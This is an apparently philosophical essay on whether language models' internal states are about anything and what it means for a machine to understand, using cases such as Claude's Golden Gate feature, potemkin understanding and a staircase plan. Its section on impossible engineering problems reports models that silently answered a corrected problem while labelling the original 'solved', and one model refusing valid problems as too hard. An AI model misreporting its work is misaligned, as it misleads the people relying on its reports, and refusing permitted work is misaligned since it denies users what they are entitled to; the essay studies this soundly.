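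The conclusion depends on what we expected the network to represent. Someone who can use Kepler's ellipses can predict where Mars will be without any idea of force, and his beliefs are still about Mars. So the wrong law is good evidence that the network lacks Newton's explanation in a form it can readily apply, but much weaker evidence that it represents nothing about where planets are. It also doesn't show that a network of this type could never find the correct law. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) treats this failure as unexplained and looks for its cause in the assumptions about the data that are built into a network's design.

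### Flowers, hands and smells

A text or a list of numbers can convey the structure of maps, boards and orbits, but perhaps not the smell of a rose. In a 2025 study in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Qihui Xu and colleagues compared human and model ratings of about 4,400 words. People had rated, for example, how pleasant or familiar the thing each word named was, how strongly they experienced it through each sense, and how much they used parts of the body such as the hands or mouth in dealing with it. The researchers asked models from OpenAI and Google for the same ratings.

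The models agreed most with people on dimensions that have little to do with the senses or movement, less on sensory dimensions, and least on movement. Models trained on images as well as text were closer to people on the visual dimensions. This suggests that visual training adds something text doesn't easily supply, although models with and without it usually differ in other ways too.

These ratings are outputs, so the study provides only indirect evidence about internal states. A model might rate roses as fragrant because people often write that they are. A rating also doesn't show whether an image influenced it, since models fluently described missing images. But the pattern is evidence against the idea that text alone conveys every part of a human concept equally well.

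### A bridge inside Claude

To find a concept inside a large model, researchers often look for features, which are directions in its internal states that become active for a particular kind of input. In 2024, Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic identified millions of features in the company's model Claude 3 Sonnet, including one that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), Beckmann and Queloz use this feature to ask when a feature counts as a representation, as part of a larger account of kinds of understanding.

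The feature became active when the bridge came up in different languages, in descriptions that didn't name it, and in pictures. The Anthropic team also checked whether the feature responded to bridges or famous landmarks in general. Similar bridges and other sights in San Francisco activated it only weakly. These results are strong evidence that someone can tell from the feature whether the bridge is under discussion.

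When the team fixed the feature's activity at ten times its normal maximum, the model brought every conversation round to the bridge. Asked about its physical form, it replied, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge." Beckmann and Queloz take this as evidence that the system exploits the feature to produce its output. The result does show that the feature can affect what the model writes. But ten times the maximum is far outside the model's ordinary operation, and Beckmann and Queloz also cite a stricter requirement, that the system's use of a feature should help to explain why it succeeds at its task. If turning the feature off left the model unable to answer ordinary questions about the bridge, that would be more direct evidence that the requirement is met.

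The model's false reply does not by itself show that the feature can be wrong and so is about something. The researchers had forced the feature to be active, and whether the forced state counts as a mistake depends on what the feature is supposed to do. Beckmann and Queloz follow Coelho Mollo and Millière in holding that training can give a state the function of representing the Golden Gate Bridge. No intervention can establish that function by itself, because it depends on why training preserved the feature. It would be more revealing if, without anyone arranging it, a misleading description of another bridge activated the feature and the model then described that bridge as having the Golden Gate's length, colour and location.

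## Does aboutness depend on consciousness?

Suppose researchers showed that training had given Claude's Golden Gate feature the function of representing the bridge, and that the feature sometimes responded to another bridge by mistake. A defender of teleosemantics would then say that the feature is about the Golden Gate Bridge. But some philosophers think all original aboutness comes from phenomenal consciousness. For them, evidence about a state's causes, function or structure could not show that the state is about anything unless it also showed that the machine was conscious, and there is no agreed test for machine consciousness.

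### Experience as the source

Kriegel, in *The Phenomenal Intentionality Research Program*, explains the view by comparing it with causal theories. On those theories, aboutness first arises when a state inside an animal starts to track something outside it. Words and paintings can then get their aboutness from such states. Kriegel keeps this two-stage account but replaces tracking with experience. When a woman sees a red cube, her experience is about a red cube because of what it is like to have it, and the note she writes about the cube gets its aboutness from her.

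The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality* (2016) distinguishes three versions of this idea. The weak version, which many philosophers accept, is that some states are about things purely because of what it is like to be in them. The moderate version, which Kriegel, Terence Horgan and John Tienson hold, adds that every other intentional state gets its content at least partly from states of that kind. The strong version, which Angela Mendelovici defends, is that every intentional state is of the first kind. The weak version leaves open that the bridge feature is about the bridge for some other reason.

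Even the moderate and strong versions don't automatically exclude machines. On the encyclopedia's reading, they cover all actual intentional states, not all possible ones, so someone who has established the view for people and animals needs a further reason to apply it to a new kind of system. The view also leaves open what consciousness is. If consciousness depends only on causal organisation, as Chalmers argues, a machine with the right organisation would be conscious and could have thoughts about things. Evidence about its internal structure would then matter only as evidence that it was conscious.

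### A crooked picture

Horgan and Tienson (2002) argue that experience determines content independently of the outside world. Suppose a woman sees a picture hanging crooked on her wall. Her phenomenal duplicate is a creature whose experience has always been exactly like hers. It could be a brain in a vat that receives signals from a computer, with no picture nearby. Its experience is still accurate only if there is a crooked picture in front of it. The duplicate can also have the experience of checking this with a spirit level, as the woman can actually do.

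Horgan and Tienson build from this to the rest of the duplicate's mind. The duplicate accepts what it seems to see, and doing so feels the same as it does for her, so they say that it shares her beliefs about what she sees. It can then think that there is beer in the fridge or form scientific theories. Causal theories have trouble with this case because the brain in the vat has never had any contact with pictures or beer.

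Robert Wilson objects that our intuitions about brains in vats already depend on our theories, so opponents can reject them. In response to a similar argument by Charles Siewert, Brie Gertler objected that content and experience may always occur together because content gives rise to experience, not the other way round. Bailey and Richards (2013), in *Horgan and Tienson on phenomenology and intentionality*, find inadequate reason to think that experience determines even beliefs about what we perceive, and positive reason to doubt that it determines thoughts about anything else.

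### Rabbits and rabbit parts

The second main argument is that causes and functions leave content indeterminate. W. V. Quine's example was the difference between a rabbit and undetached rabbit parts, such as a leg or an ear that is still attached. Wherever there is one there is the other, so for any internal state,

P(rabbit | state) = P(undetached rabbit parts | state).

An experimenter can test a frog with lead pellets instead of flies, but she can't show a fox a rabbit without its parts. Catching rabbits also fed the fox's ancestors exactly when catching undetached rabbit parts did, so it is hard to see how natural selection could favour one content over the other.

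Saul Kripke described a similar problem for arithmetic. Let "quus" be an operation that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise. If a network is trained only on sums of numbers below 57, its training examples fit both addition and quus. Answering 120 to 60 + 60 would rule out quus, but not an operation that differs from addition only at numbers too large for the network to handle.

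Horgan and Tienson say that we can tell which content we are thinking because thoughts with different contents feel different. They argue that the difference isn't only in the words going through our heads. The sentence "Visiting relatives can be boring" can be about relatives who visit or about going to see relatives, and the two readings feel different even though the words sound the same. Critics suspect that the difference lies in accompanying images, perhaps of an aunt on the sofa or a long drive. Wilson tried thinking twice that George Bush was president. The first time he had images of a speech on CNN, and the second time he noticed nothing distinctly Bush-like. Mendelovici holds the strong version, but she also thinks that thoughts involve too little experience to determine everything we ordinarily take them to be about.

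Even if thoughts do feel different, the argument implies dualism about consciousness, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. Suppose that someone's experience determines whether she is thinking of rabbits or of rabbit parts, but the physical facts don't. Then the physical facts don't determine her experience either. Someone who thinks consciousness is physical therefore has to reject a premise. They can say that our thoughts are less determinate than they seem, or that physical facts do determine their content in a way nobody has worked out. If physical facts do, facts of the same kind might determine what a machine's states are about.

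The philosopher Woodward thinks indeterminacy is only a symptom of a deeper problem, which is that causal relations can't by themselves make one thing be about another. That may be so, but a critic could equally ask why a feeling should be about anything beyond itself. Defenders of the consciousness-based view answer that we can't conceive of someone having a reddish experience that doesn't represent red. This is plausible for colours but much less so for thoughts about democracy or square roots.

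### Searle's connection principle

A person is not conscious of most of her beliefs at any given moment. Searle allowed for this with his connection principle, that an unconscious state is intentional only if it could in principle become conscious.

Searle's argument starts from what he called aspectual shape, the way a mental state represents its object. Hesperus and Phosphorus, the ancient names for the evening star and the morning star, both refer to Venus. Someone who doesn't know this can hope to see Hesperus tonight without hoping to see Phosphorus. Searle held that no facts about neurons or behaviour could determine whether a state represents Venus as Hesperus or as Phosphorus. He thought only consciousness could, so an unconscious hope about Hesperus must be a disposition to have conscious thoughts about Hesperus. He accepted that much of what cognitive scientists call unconscious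 representation, such as the rules supposed to guide vision and grammar, is then only brain activity with a useful function.

The phrase "in principle" is hard to interpret. Searle described people whose desire for water is blocked from ever becoming conscious. On one reading, the desire still counts as potentially conscious because the same brain state becomes conscious in other people. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore argued that no account of "potentially conscious" makes the principle both plausible and strong enough to threaten cognitive science. González Castán (1999), in *The Connection Principle and the classificatory scheme of reality*, thinks the principle gives no coherent picture of unconscious mental states. Searle said that such states, while unconscious, consist only of neurophysiology, which makes it puzzling how they could have an aspect that neurophysiology can't supply.

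A language model could also have separate internal states for "Superman" and "Clark Kent", two names for one man. If changing the first state affected what the model writes about the hero, and changing the second affected what it writes about the reporter, the states would represent him differently in the sense that matters for explaining the model's output. Searle would deny that this is aspectual shape. But Robert Van Gulick objects that Searle has already included consciousness in that notion, and that on a more neutral understanding of aspectual shape, something other than consciousness could also explain it.

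### A cluster of reds

Lerchner makes a similar claim about concepts. Suppose a program sorts millions of camera readings by similarity and finds a dense group with high red values and low green and blue values. It can assign new readings to the group correctly even though nobody labelled it. Lerchner denies that this group is the concept red. On his account, an animal forms the concept by meeting many red things and isolating what its experiences of them have in common, so without experience there is nothing to make the concept from. He adds that someone who has the concepts "red" and "whale" can combine them to imagine a flying red whale, whereas a program only follows the rules of combination.

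This is more convincing for red than for most concepts. People can also think about ultraviolet light and electrons, which they can't see. Lerchner could say that they build these concepts from ones that come from experience, as Harnad's learner builds "zebra" from "horse" and "stripes". But Harnad's explanation relies on sorting sensory input, which a network can do. Lerchner needs to explain why sorting isn't enough unless someone also has the experience, and in the case of the cluster he mostly asserts that it isn't.

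### Content without experience

The obvious reply is that people have many unconscious states that seem to be about things. A much-studied patient with brain damage, known as D.F., could not say how a slot was tilted, but she turned a card to the right angle when she posted it through. Many scientists attribute this to the dorsal stream, a brain pathway that guides movement without producing visual experience. Some state in her brain apparently represented the angle of the slot, and would have been wrong if the card had hit the edge.

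Cognitive scientists explain vision, language and navigation by internal representations without first asking whether the representations are conscious. An explanation of how a rat's place cells help it get home doesn't depend on what it is like to be the rat. *Searle and the "deep unconscious"* answers Searle using Millikan's theory of functions, which defines intentionality without mentioning consciousness.

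Those who trace aboutness to experience have several answers, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out:

- Searle and Mendelovici deny that states like those in D.F.'s dorsal stream are intentional. Mendelovici accepts that they track things and have functions, and that treating them as representations can be useful.
- David Bourget and David Pitt suggest that some of them may be conscious after all, although the person is not aware of the experience.
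- Bourget also argues that some get their content from the rest of the organism. Low-level visual systems, he says, don't seem intentional if we imagine them outside the animal.
- Kriegel holds that an unconscious state has a certain content if an ideal interpreter, who is perfectly rational and knows all the relevant facts, would ascribe that content to it.

Mendelovici's answer makes the dispute about D.F. partly verbal, since both sides agree about what the state does. The same would be true of the bridge feature, because researchers could still say what it tracks and how the model uses it, whichever side is right about the word "intentional". Kriegel's answer goes further, because nothing in his definition requires the state to belong to a conscious creature. An ideal interpreter might therefore ascribe content to a machine from the kind of evidence that probes and interventions provide.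 The content would still be derived, because it would depend on the interpreter's conscious thoughts.

### Cats controlled from Mars

A different objection is that experience can't determine what words for natural kinds refer to. Hilary Putnam imagined that cats might turn out to be robots controlled from Mars. Suppose this is true on a distant planet that otherwise looks just like ours. A man here and his double there have exactly the same experiences, and both think, "Cats are animals." The man is right and his double is wrong, so they must be thinking about different things.

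Horgan and Tienson agree that the two thoughts refer to different creatures. They say that experience sets a requirement, roughly that these small furry things that meow belong to a natural kind, and the surroundings determine what meets it. The same experiences in a brain in a vat would set the same requirement, but nothing would meet it, so the brain's thoughts about cats would refer to nothing. On this account, reference always depends on experience. Katalin Farkas and Pitt go further and deny that content depends on the environment at all.

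The two-part account has to explain how Lucy could refer to Peano when her only belief about him was false. It can do so if her requirement is just "the man whom others call Peano". But then her word refers to him mainly because of how other people use the name, and it is less clear why she has to be conscious for it to do so.

### Four possible machines

Consciousness and aboutness give four combinations, and the parties differ over which of them a machine could have.

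| Conscious? | States about anything? | Who accepts that a machine could be like this |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Chalmers, if it has the causal organisation of a brain; Horgan and Tienson can agree if a machine can be conscious |
| No | Yes | Defenders of teleosemantics, if training can give states functions; Kriegel can accept it for derived content only |
| Yes | No | Krzanowski, for the meaning of a model's words; those who think that sensations aren't about anything |
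| No | No | Searle, for any machine that merely runs a program |

Lerchner is hard to classify, because he denies that a robot running a program has experience or concepts but allows that its symbols can refer to things.

Krzanowski (2025), in *Consciousness, normativity, and intrinsic meaning in large language models*, argues that consciousness alone would not make a language model mean anything by its words. In his thought experiment, someone copies hieroglyphs with full attention but no idea what they mean. This is a fair warning against assuming that consciousness would give meaning to every symbol a machine handles. But the copyist's experience is still about the shapes in front of her, so Horgan and Tienson can accept the example.

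Pains and itches are better candidates for consciousness without aboutness. Many philosophers have held that such sensations are not about anything. Horgan and Tienson call this view separatism when it is combined with the claim that beliefs have no experiential character of their own. They reply that we feel a pain as being somewhere in the body, which is why people can feel pain in a limb they have lost.

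### Can it be harmed?

Whether a machine's states are about anything is a separate question from whether anyone can harm it. The robot's map of the flat may represent the kitchen, and an engineer who deletes the link to the hall makes the map wrong, but we have no reason to think she has hurt the robot. Even a state that represents damage to the robot's arm need not be painful.

In *Understanding without Consciousness*, Sassoli de Bianchi and Sassoli de Bianchi (2026) distinguish the structure of meaning from conscious access to it, and deny that understanding requires experience. If they are right, a machine could understand a sentence about toothache without being able to suffer. If aboutness depends on consciousness, a machine with original aboutness would have experiences, but they might be neither pleasant nor unpleasant.

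Some philosophers think that frustrating a being's desires can harm it even if it feels nothing. But having desires requires more than representation. A robot's map can represent the kitchen without the robot wanting to go there. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein ask separately whether language models have internal representations and whether they have the dispositions to act that go with beliefs and desires.

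If pains aren't about anything, a machine could suffer without understanding anything. Lerchner concludes that highly capable AI need not be a moral patient (a being whose welfare matters for its own sake) and that developers can treat it as a tool. Someone who rejects his argument against conscious programs can't reach the same conclusion just by showing that the machine's words mean nothing to it.

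## When is it right to say that a machine understands?

A frog's visual detector may be about flies, but few people would say that the frog understands flies. Understanding requires more than having a state that is about something, and philosophers disagree about what else it requires.

An architect gives a computer system the plan of a house and asks it to check the stairs. According to the plan, the upper floor is 2.6 m above the lower one, and the stair has 12 risers (the vertical parts of the steps), each 200 mm high. The system reports that the stair stops 200 mm short of the upper floor and proposes a thirteenth riser. Its arithmetic is correct:

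12 × 200 = 2,400 mm, and 2,600 − 2,400 = 200 mm.

If a carpenter had given this answer, the architect would probably say without hesitation that he understood the plan. Whether she should say the same of the system depends on what she means by "understand" and what else she knows about it.

### Sentences, subjects and explanations

Understanding the sentence "The stair has 12 risers" requires knowing what it says about the stair. Understanding stairs as a subject also requires knowing how their parts affect one another. For example, a thirteenth riser needs another tread, so if the treads are 250 mm deep, the stair becomes 250 mm longer and may block a door at the bottom. Understanding an explanation of why the stair stops short of the floor above requires seeing which facts are responsible, in this case the number and height of the risers rather than the depth of the treads.

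A person can understand sentences about a subject without understanding the subject itself. A translator could understand every sentence of a manual on stairs and still be unable to design a staircase. The system's reply is good evidence that it can handle the sentences on the plan, but weaker evidence that it understands stairs, because it didn't mention the extra length.

Beckmann and Queloz find broad agreement among epistemologists that understanding means grasping connections, not just collecting facts. Jonathan Kvanvig, for instance, describes it as grasping the conceptual and explanatory links between pieces of information. Others stress what this grasp lets people do, such as deal with new situations and work out what would happen if things were different.

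Following a process is different from explaining it. *TempoBench* (2025) tested whether language models could trace how a system moves from step to step and, separately, identify the smallest set of causes of a result. All the leading models got at least 75% of the steps right. Models without extended reasoning found about 94% of the real causes, but only about 48% of the conditions they named were real causes.

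People also use "understand" for an experience, the feeling that something makes sense. That feeling is a poor guide to ability. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) cites research by Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil, whose participants thought they knew how bicycles and zips work until they had to explain them in detail. The ability can also occur without the feeling, as when a carpenter works out his hundredth stair of the year. If the architect is asking about the experience, she needs to know whether the system is conscious, which she cannot learn from its answers about stairs. To judge its ability, she needs to know what else it can do.

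### Treating the system as a believer

On Dennett's view, the architect could answer her question without looking inside the system. He distinguished three ways of predicting what a thing will do. We can use the laws of physics, assume it will work as designed, or adopt what he called the intentional stance. This means treating it as a rational agent and working out what it will do, given the beliefs and desires it ought to have. Someone playing against a chess computer can't calculate what its circuits will do, but she can expect it to protect its queen. For Dennett, anything whose behaviour we can reliably predict in this way really does have beliefs, and there is no deeper fact about whether it has them.

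So the architect should test how well the stance predicts what the system does. If the system believes what the plan shows and wants the stair to reach the upper floor, it should drop its objection when she lowers that floor to 2.4 m. It should object again if she restores the height and draws 13 risers of 190 mm, which reach only 2,470 mm.

An obvious objection is that this makes beliefs too easy to have. Dennett himself pointed out that we could credit a lectern with the belief that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and the desire to stay there. We would then predict, correctly, that it won't move. People readily attribute minds to things. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) describes a classic experiment in which people watched an animation of simple geometric shapes and saw pursuit, conflict and fear. It also discusses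 the ELIZA effect, named after an early chatbot whose users credited it with understanding and empathy because of superficial cues in its language.

Dennett's answer about the lectern was that its supposed beliefs don't help us predict anything we couldn't have predicted without them. "Real Patterns" (1991) extends this idea by arguing that a pattern in data is real if someone could use it to describe the data more briefly than by listing every item. Suppose the architect tests the system on every height from 2,400 to 3,000 mm, every number of risers from 10 to 16 and every riser height from 170 to 220 mm, in whole numbers. That makes 601 × 7 × 51 = 214,557 stairs. She could list all the answers, or she could write, "It believes the plan and wants the risers to add up to the height." If that sentence gives the wrong prediction for 2% of the stairs, she has to add 4,291 exceptions, but her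 description is still far shorter than the list, so the pattern is there whether or not anyone has noticed it.

This answer rules out the lectern, and any chatbot that soon stops behaving as an understanding listener would. Cappelen and Dever think the impression of talking to someone fades quickly with ELIZA but not with present-day language models. Freire and colleagues object that models can become less accurate in long conversations, and that even perfect consistency wouldn't show that users are right to see a mind behind the words. Dennett could accept the first point but would reject the second, because on his view a sufficiently reliable pattern is all there is to having a mind of this kind.

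Ned Block described a machine that would test this view. It looks up every reply in an enormous table, so it behaves just like an intelligent speaker without working anything out. Dennett's defenders can say that nobody could build it, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ messages of 100 tokens, and the table would need a row for each. But a table for the architect's 214,557 stairs would fit easily on a phone, so for a narrow task like hers, a real pattern in the answers doesn't show whether the system compares any heights.

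### Three kinds of understanding inside a model

Beckmann and Queloz think the mechanism matters, and use it to distinguish three kinds of understanding. A model has conceptual understanding when it connects the different ways one thing can appear, as Claude's Golden Gate feature does for the bridge. It has state-of-the-world understanding when it connects such features according to the facts, for example by linking Michael Jordan with basketball. This includes tracking changes, as the Othello network did with its board. It has principled understanding when it stops relying on separate facts and uses a compact mechanism, or circuit, that produces them all.

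In the stair example, a machine would have conceptual understanding if it used the same internal state for risers whether the plan names them in English or shows them as lines. It would have state-of-the-world understanding if it linked this particular stair to its 12 risers and 2.6 m height, and updated those links when the architect edited the plan. It would have principled understanding if it had a mechanism that multiplies and compares for any stair.

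Their best example of principled understanding is a small network that Neel Nanda and others trained to add numbers on a clock with 113 hours. On this clock, 55 + 71 = 126 wraps round to 13. The network first memorised its training examples and did badly on new sums. After about 10,000 passes through the examples, its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100%. The researchers found that it had learned to treat numbers as angles. To add a and b, it gives each possible answer c a score based on

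cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113),

where k is a whole number that sets how fast the angle turns. The right answer always scores 1. If k is 1, the answers on either side of it score 0.998, which is too close for comfort. If k is 10, they score only 0.85, but an answer eleven places away scores 0.99. The network solved this problem by combining five values of k, so that only the right answer scores highly on all of them.

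The network is clearly doing more than memorising a table. But a pocket calculator also has a compact mechanism for adding any two numbers, and few people would say that it understands arithmetic. Beckmann and Queloz could answer that the network discovered its method from examples, whereas engineers built the calculator's method in. Understanding would then depend partly on how the mechanism arose, and examining the circuit alone wouldn't be enough. They could also accept that the calculator has a very narrow kind of understanding, which fits their wish to replace the yes-or-no question with a finer one.

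### When shortcuts give the same answer

Beckmann and Queloz also report that language models seldom rely on a single mechanism. When Claude 3.5 adds 36 and 59, one mechanism estimates that the sum is near 92, while others work out its final digits. Together they produce 95. Other mechanisms are much cruder, including memorised passages and associations that happen to work most of the time. Beckmann and Queloz call the result a "motley mix" and compare it to a huge committee whose members vary greatly in expertise and mostly work alone.

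A model can therefore have a good mechanism for a task and still get the task wrong. Researchers have found a circuit that handles the logical form of simple arguments correctly, but other mechanisms that respond to the subject matter can override it. A model is less likely to accept a valid argument when its premises are absurd, as in "All apples are vegetations, all vegetations are institutions, so some apples are institutions."

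Suppose many plans in the system's training data had 13 risers for a height of 2.6 m. The system might then have both a mechanism that compares heights and an association between 2.6 m and 13 risers. On the architect's plan, both lead to a thirteenth riser. They conflict when she draws 13 risers of 190 mm, which total 2.47 m, because only the mechanism would detect the shortfall.

A carpenter probably remembers the usual number of risers too, and this doesn't count against his understanding as long as he does the sum when something looks odd. Beckmann and Queloz note that people can override their shortcuts and look for a few principles that explain many facts, while models seem to have little central control of this kind. They conclude that even broad success doesn't justify trusting a model as we would trust a person who understands. The system arguably understands the stair if the comparison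 determines the answer whenever the two mechanisms disagree, even if the association usually helps.

### Defining a haiku without recognising one

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, looked for similar conflicts in models' output. They argue that exams work for people because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables, when the middle line should have seven, will make the same mistake in every haiku. An examiner can therefore find the misunderstanding with a few well-chosen questions.

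They call such a set of questions a keystone. Let f*(x) be the correct verdict on whether an example x falls under a concept, and let f(x) be somebody's own verdict. A minimal set of questions S is a keystone if, for every f that a human being might have,

f(x) = f*(x) for all x in S implies f = f*.

This may not hold for models, which could misunderstand concepts in ways that no person does. A model has "potemkin understanding" if it answers the keystone questions correctly but still misunderstands the concept. The name comes from the sham villages of the Potemkin legend.

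The researchers used definitions as keystones, asking seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models got 94.2% of the definitions right. They then had to decide whether examples fitted the concept, write examples of their own and edit existing ones. Even when they had defined the concept correctly, they misclassified about 27% of the examples and got 40% of the answers wrong on each of the other two tasks. In one case, GPT-4o explained the ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, wrote lines that didn't follow it, and then recognised that they didn't rhyme.

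The published rate for classification is 0.55 because the researchers doubled the share of errors, 0.27, so that random guessing would score 1. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, complains that this makes the numbers look bigger. The complaint is fair for classification, but the post also halves the figures for writing and editing, which the researchers hadn't doubled. Some of the more detailed figures are based on very few answers. For instance, two models failed every time they had to construct an example in game theory, but each had at most nine attempts.

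The post's main objection is that people also memorise definitions they can't apply, and that the researchers tested no people. This seriously weakens their claim that no human would give such a combination of answers. The researchers partly anticipated the objection by counting only the concepts for which a model had also classified several examples correctly. On those concepts, the models did only modestly better on further questions.

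Another test measured whether the models were consistent. Each model produced an example or a counterexample of a concept, then judged in a separate conversation whether the concept applied to it. The models contradicted themselves about 11% of the time on average, with a rate of 32% for GPT-4o but under 2% for o3-mini, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. This kind of inconsistency was therefore already far from universal in early 2025. The safest conclusion is that a correct definition from one of these models was a poor guide to whether it could use the concept.

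### Beams that can't exist

No one appears to have published a repeat of this test on models from 2026. The closest evidence is from *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, in which Yang and Wang (2026) gave 14 models 30 pairs of mechanics problems. One problem in each pair had a solution. In the other, the researchers had changed a single value or assumption to make the situation impossible, like the stair in the architect's plan that can't reach the floor. They didn't warn the models about the impossible problems, but required them to end every reply with "solved" or "cannot solve".

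One problem concerned a beam on a bed that can push it up but can't pull it down. According to the theory, the left end lifts by 3.49 mm. In the impossible version, a gauge shows that this end moved down by 2.84 mm. GPT-6 Astra pointed out the contradiction and said it couldn't solve the problem. Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted the reading and based its answer on it.

GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 rejected all 30 impossible problems, while Haiku 4.5 rejected 2. Models that solved more ordinary problems weren't always better at rejecting impossible ones. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 19 of 25 ordinary problems but rejected only 7 impossible ones, whereas GPT-5.5 solved 16 and rejected 28.

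Between them, Claude Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5 failed to reject 12 of their 90 impossible problems, but they stated the flaw in all 12 replies. In 11 of those replies, they went on to answer a corrected version and reported the original as "solved". Other AI models judged whether a reply stated the flaw, though the researchers also checked the numbers separately.

Unlike in the potemkin cases, the models applied the mechanics correctly but then gave a misleading report of what they had done. Yang and Wang retested four models, replacing the option "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asking them to explain the defect. Three rejected significantly more impossible problems, but three also solved fewer of the valid ones. So some of the failures depended on how the models had to answer.

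### Reckoning and judgment

Brian Cantwell Smith would probably not have been satisfied with a system that rejected every impossible beam. In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), he distinguished reckoning from judgment. Reckoning is calculation, including the very powerful kind that trained networks do. Judgment also requires a commitment to the world that the calculation is about. A system with judgment would treat its representations as answerable to the world and correct them when the two conflict. Smith thought it would also have to care about getting things right, an idea he took from Haugeland, who complained that computers don't give a damn.

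The architect can look for behaviour of this kind. Her plan contains two figures that conflict, and arithmetic doesn't show which is wrong. If the upper floor is in fact 2.4 m above the lower one, the 12 risers fit exactly, and adding the proposed thirteenth would spoil the stair. A system concerned with the house and not just the plan would make its proposal conditional on the height, and might request a measurement. It would withdraw the thirteenth riser if the height measured 2.4 m, but not if the architect merely insisted that the stair was fine.

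The same question applies to the gauge under the beam, whose reading Fable 5.1 set aside in favor of the answer the theory predicted. A good engineer would want to know whether the gauge was faulty or something was holding the beam down. The models in the experiment had no way to check, so their replies can't show whether they would have tried.

Developers could train a system to ask for measurements, and Smith could then say that it was only reckoning about when to ask. Asking is therefore evidence of judgment but not proof. Understanding also probably doesn't always require judgment in his sense. A builder who doesn't care whether the stair reaches the floor may still understand why it doesn't. His indifference is a reason not to hire him. Similarly, a system's lack of commitment might be more a reason not to rely on it than a reason to deny that it understands.

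### Why a high score or a single mistake proves little

Suppose that a system that compares heights answers 99% of ordinary stair questions correctly, while one that relies on associations answers 95% correctly. A correct answer is then only about 1.04 times as likely to come from the system that compares heights. A wrong answer seems more informative, because the system that relies on associations gives five times as many. But if the examiner mistakenly marks 3% of correct answers wrong, the apparent error rates become 4.0% and 7.9%, and the ratio falls to about two.

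Mistakes in marking are a real problem. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) separates the model's errors from faults in the question or its official answer, and from errors by the grader, which may reject a correct formula in an unfamiliar form. Yang and Wang mention an audit that revised almost half the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a well-known test. Even when the model does make a mistake, it may be a slip of the kind that people who understand the subject also make.

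A high score can also mislead because a test may not measure what its name suggests. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compares 56 benchmarks. Those that shared a scoring method, such as marking by a language model, tended to give similar results, and this mattered more than whether they were meant to measure the same concept. The effect was stronger among newer models.

Unusual cases are much better evidence than ordinary ones. Suppose the architect chooses stairs for which the usual association gives the wrong answer, and a system that compares heights gets 95% of them right while one that relies on the association gets 20%. The system that compares heights is then 4.75 times as likely to get any one of them right. She would need about 38 correct answers in a row on ordinary stairs to learn as much as she would from one correct answer on these. She should include sound plans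 too, because a system that objects to everything will catch every fault. One open-weight model in Yang and Wang's study, gpt-oss-120b, rejected 10 of the impossible problems but also 14 of the valid ones, and the only reason it gave was that they were hard to compute by hand.

### What the architect can rely on

Different accounts of understanding would lead her to look for different evidence about the system that checked the stair.

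| Account of understanding | Evidence it would take |
|---|---|
| An experience | Evidence that the system is conscious, which no answer about stairs provides |
| A reliable pattern in behaviour (Dennett) | Predictions that hold for many different stairs when she treats the system as a believer |
| Connections inside the system (Beckmann and Queloz) | A mechanism that compares the heights and prevails over shortcuts |
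| Having the concept right in every case (Mancoridis and colleagues) | Correct use of "riser" and similar terms in varied examples, as well as correct definitions |
| Judgment about the world (Smith) | Checks against the actual house, and corrections when the plan is wrong |
| Causal powers like a brain's (Searle) | Knowledge of what those powers are and whether the system has them, since in the Chinese Room the right answers were not enough |

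She can find out how reliable the system is without choosing between these accounts. If it checks 300 plans chosen at random from her own work and makes no mistakes, she can be about 95% confident that its error rate on such plans is below 1%, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. This holds only for plans of the same kind, and only until the developer changes the model. A carpenter who never made a mistake on straight stairs could probably build spiral stairs too, because we know roughly which abilities people tend to have together. We know much less about this for language models, so she should test the system on spiral stairs separately.

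She should also read the whole reply. A program that passed on only the word "solved" would have hidden the flaw in all 11 beam problems that the models had quietly corrected. And she shouldn't rely on a feeling that she understands the system. *Irresponsible Counselors* describes research by Chromik and others in which people who had read a system's explanations felt they understood it but were poor at predicting its decisions in new cases. For a single straight stair, she can do the multiplication herself.
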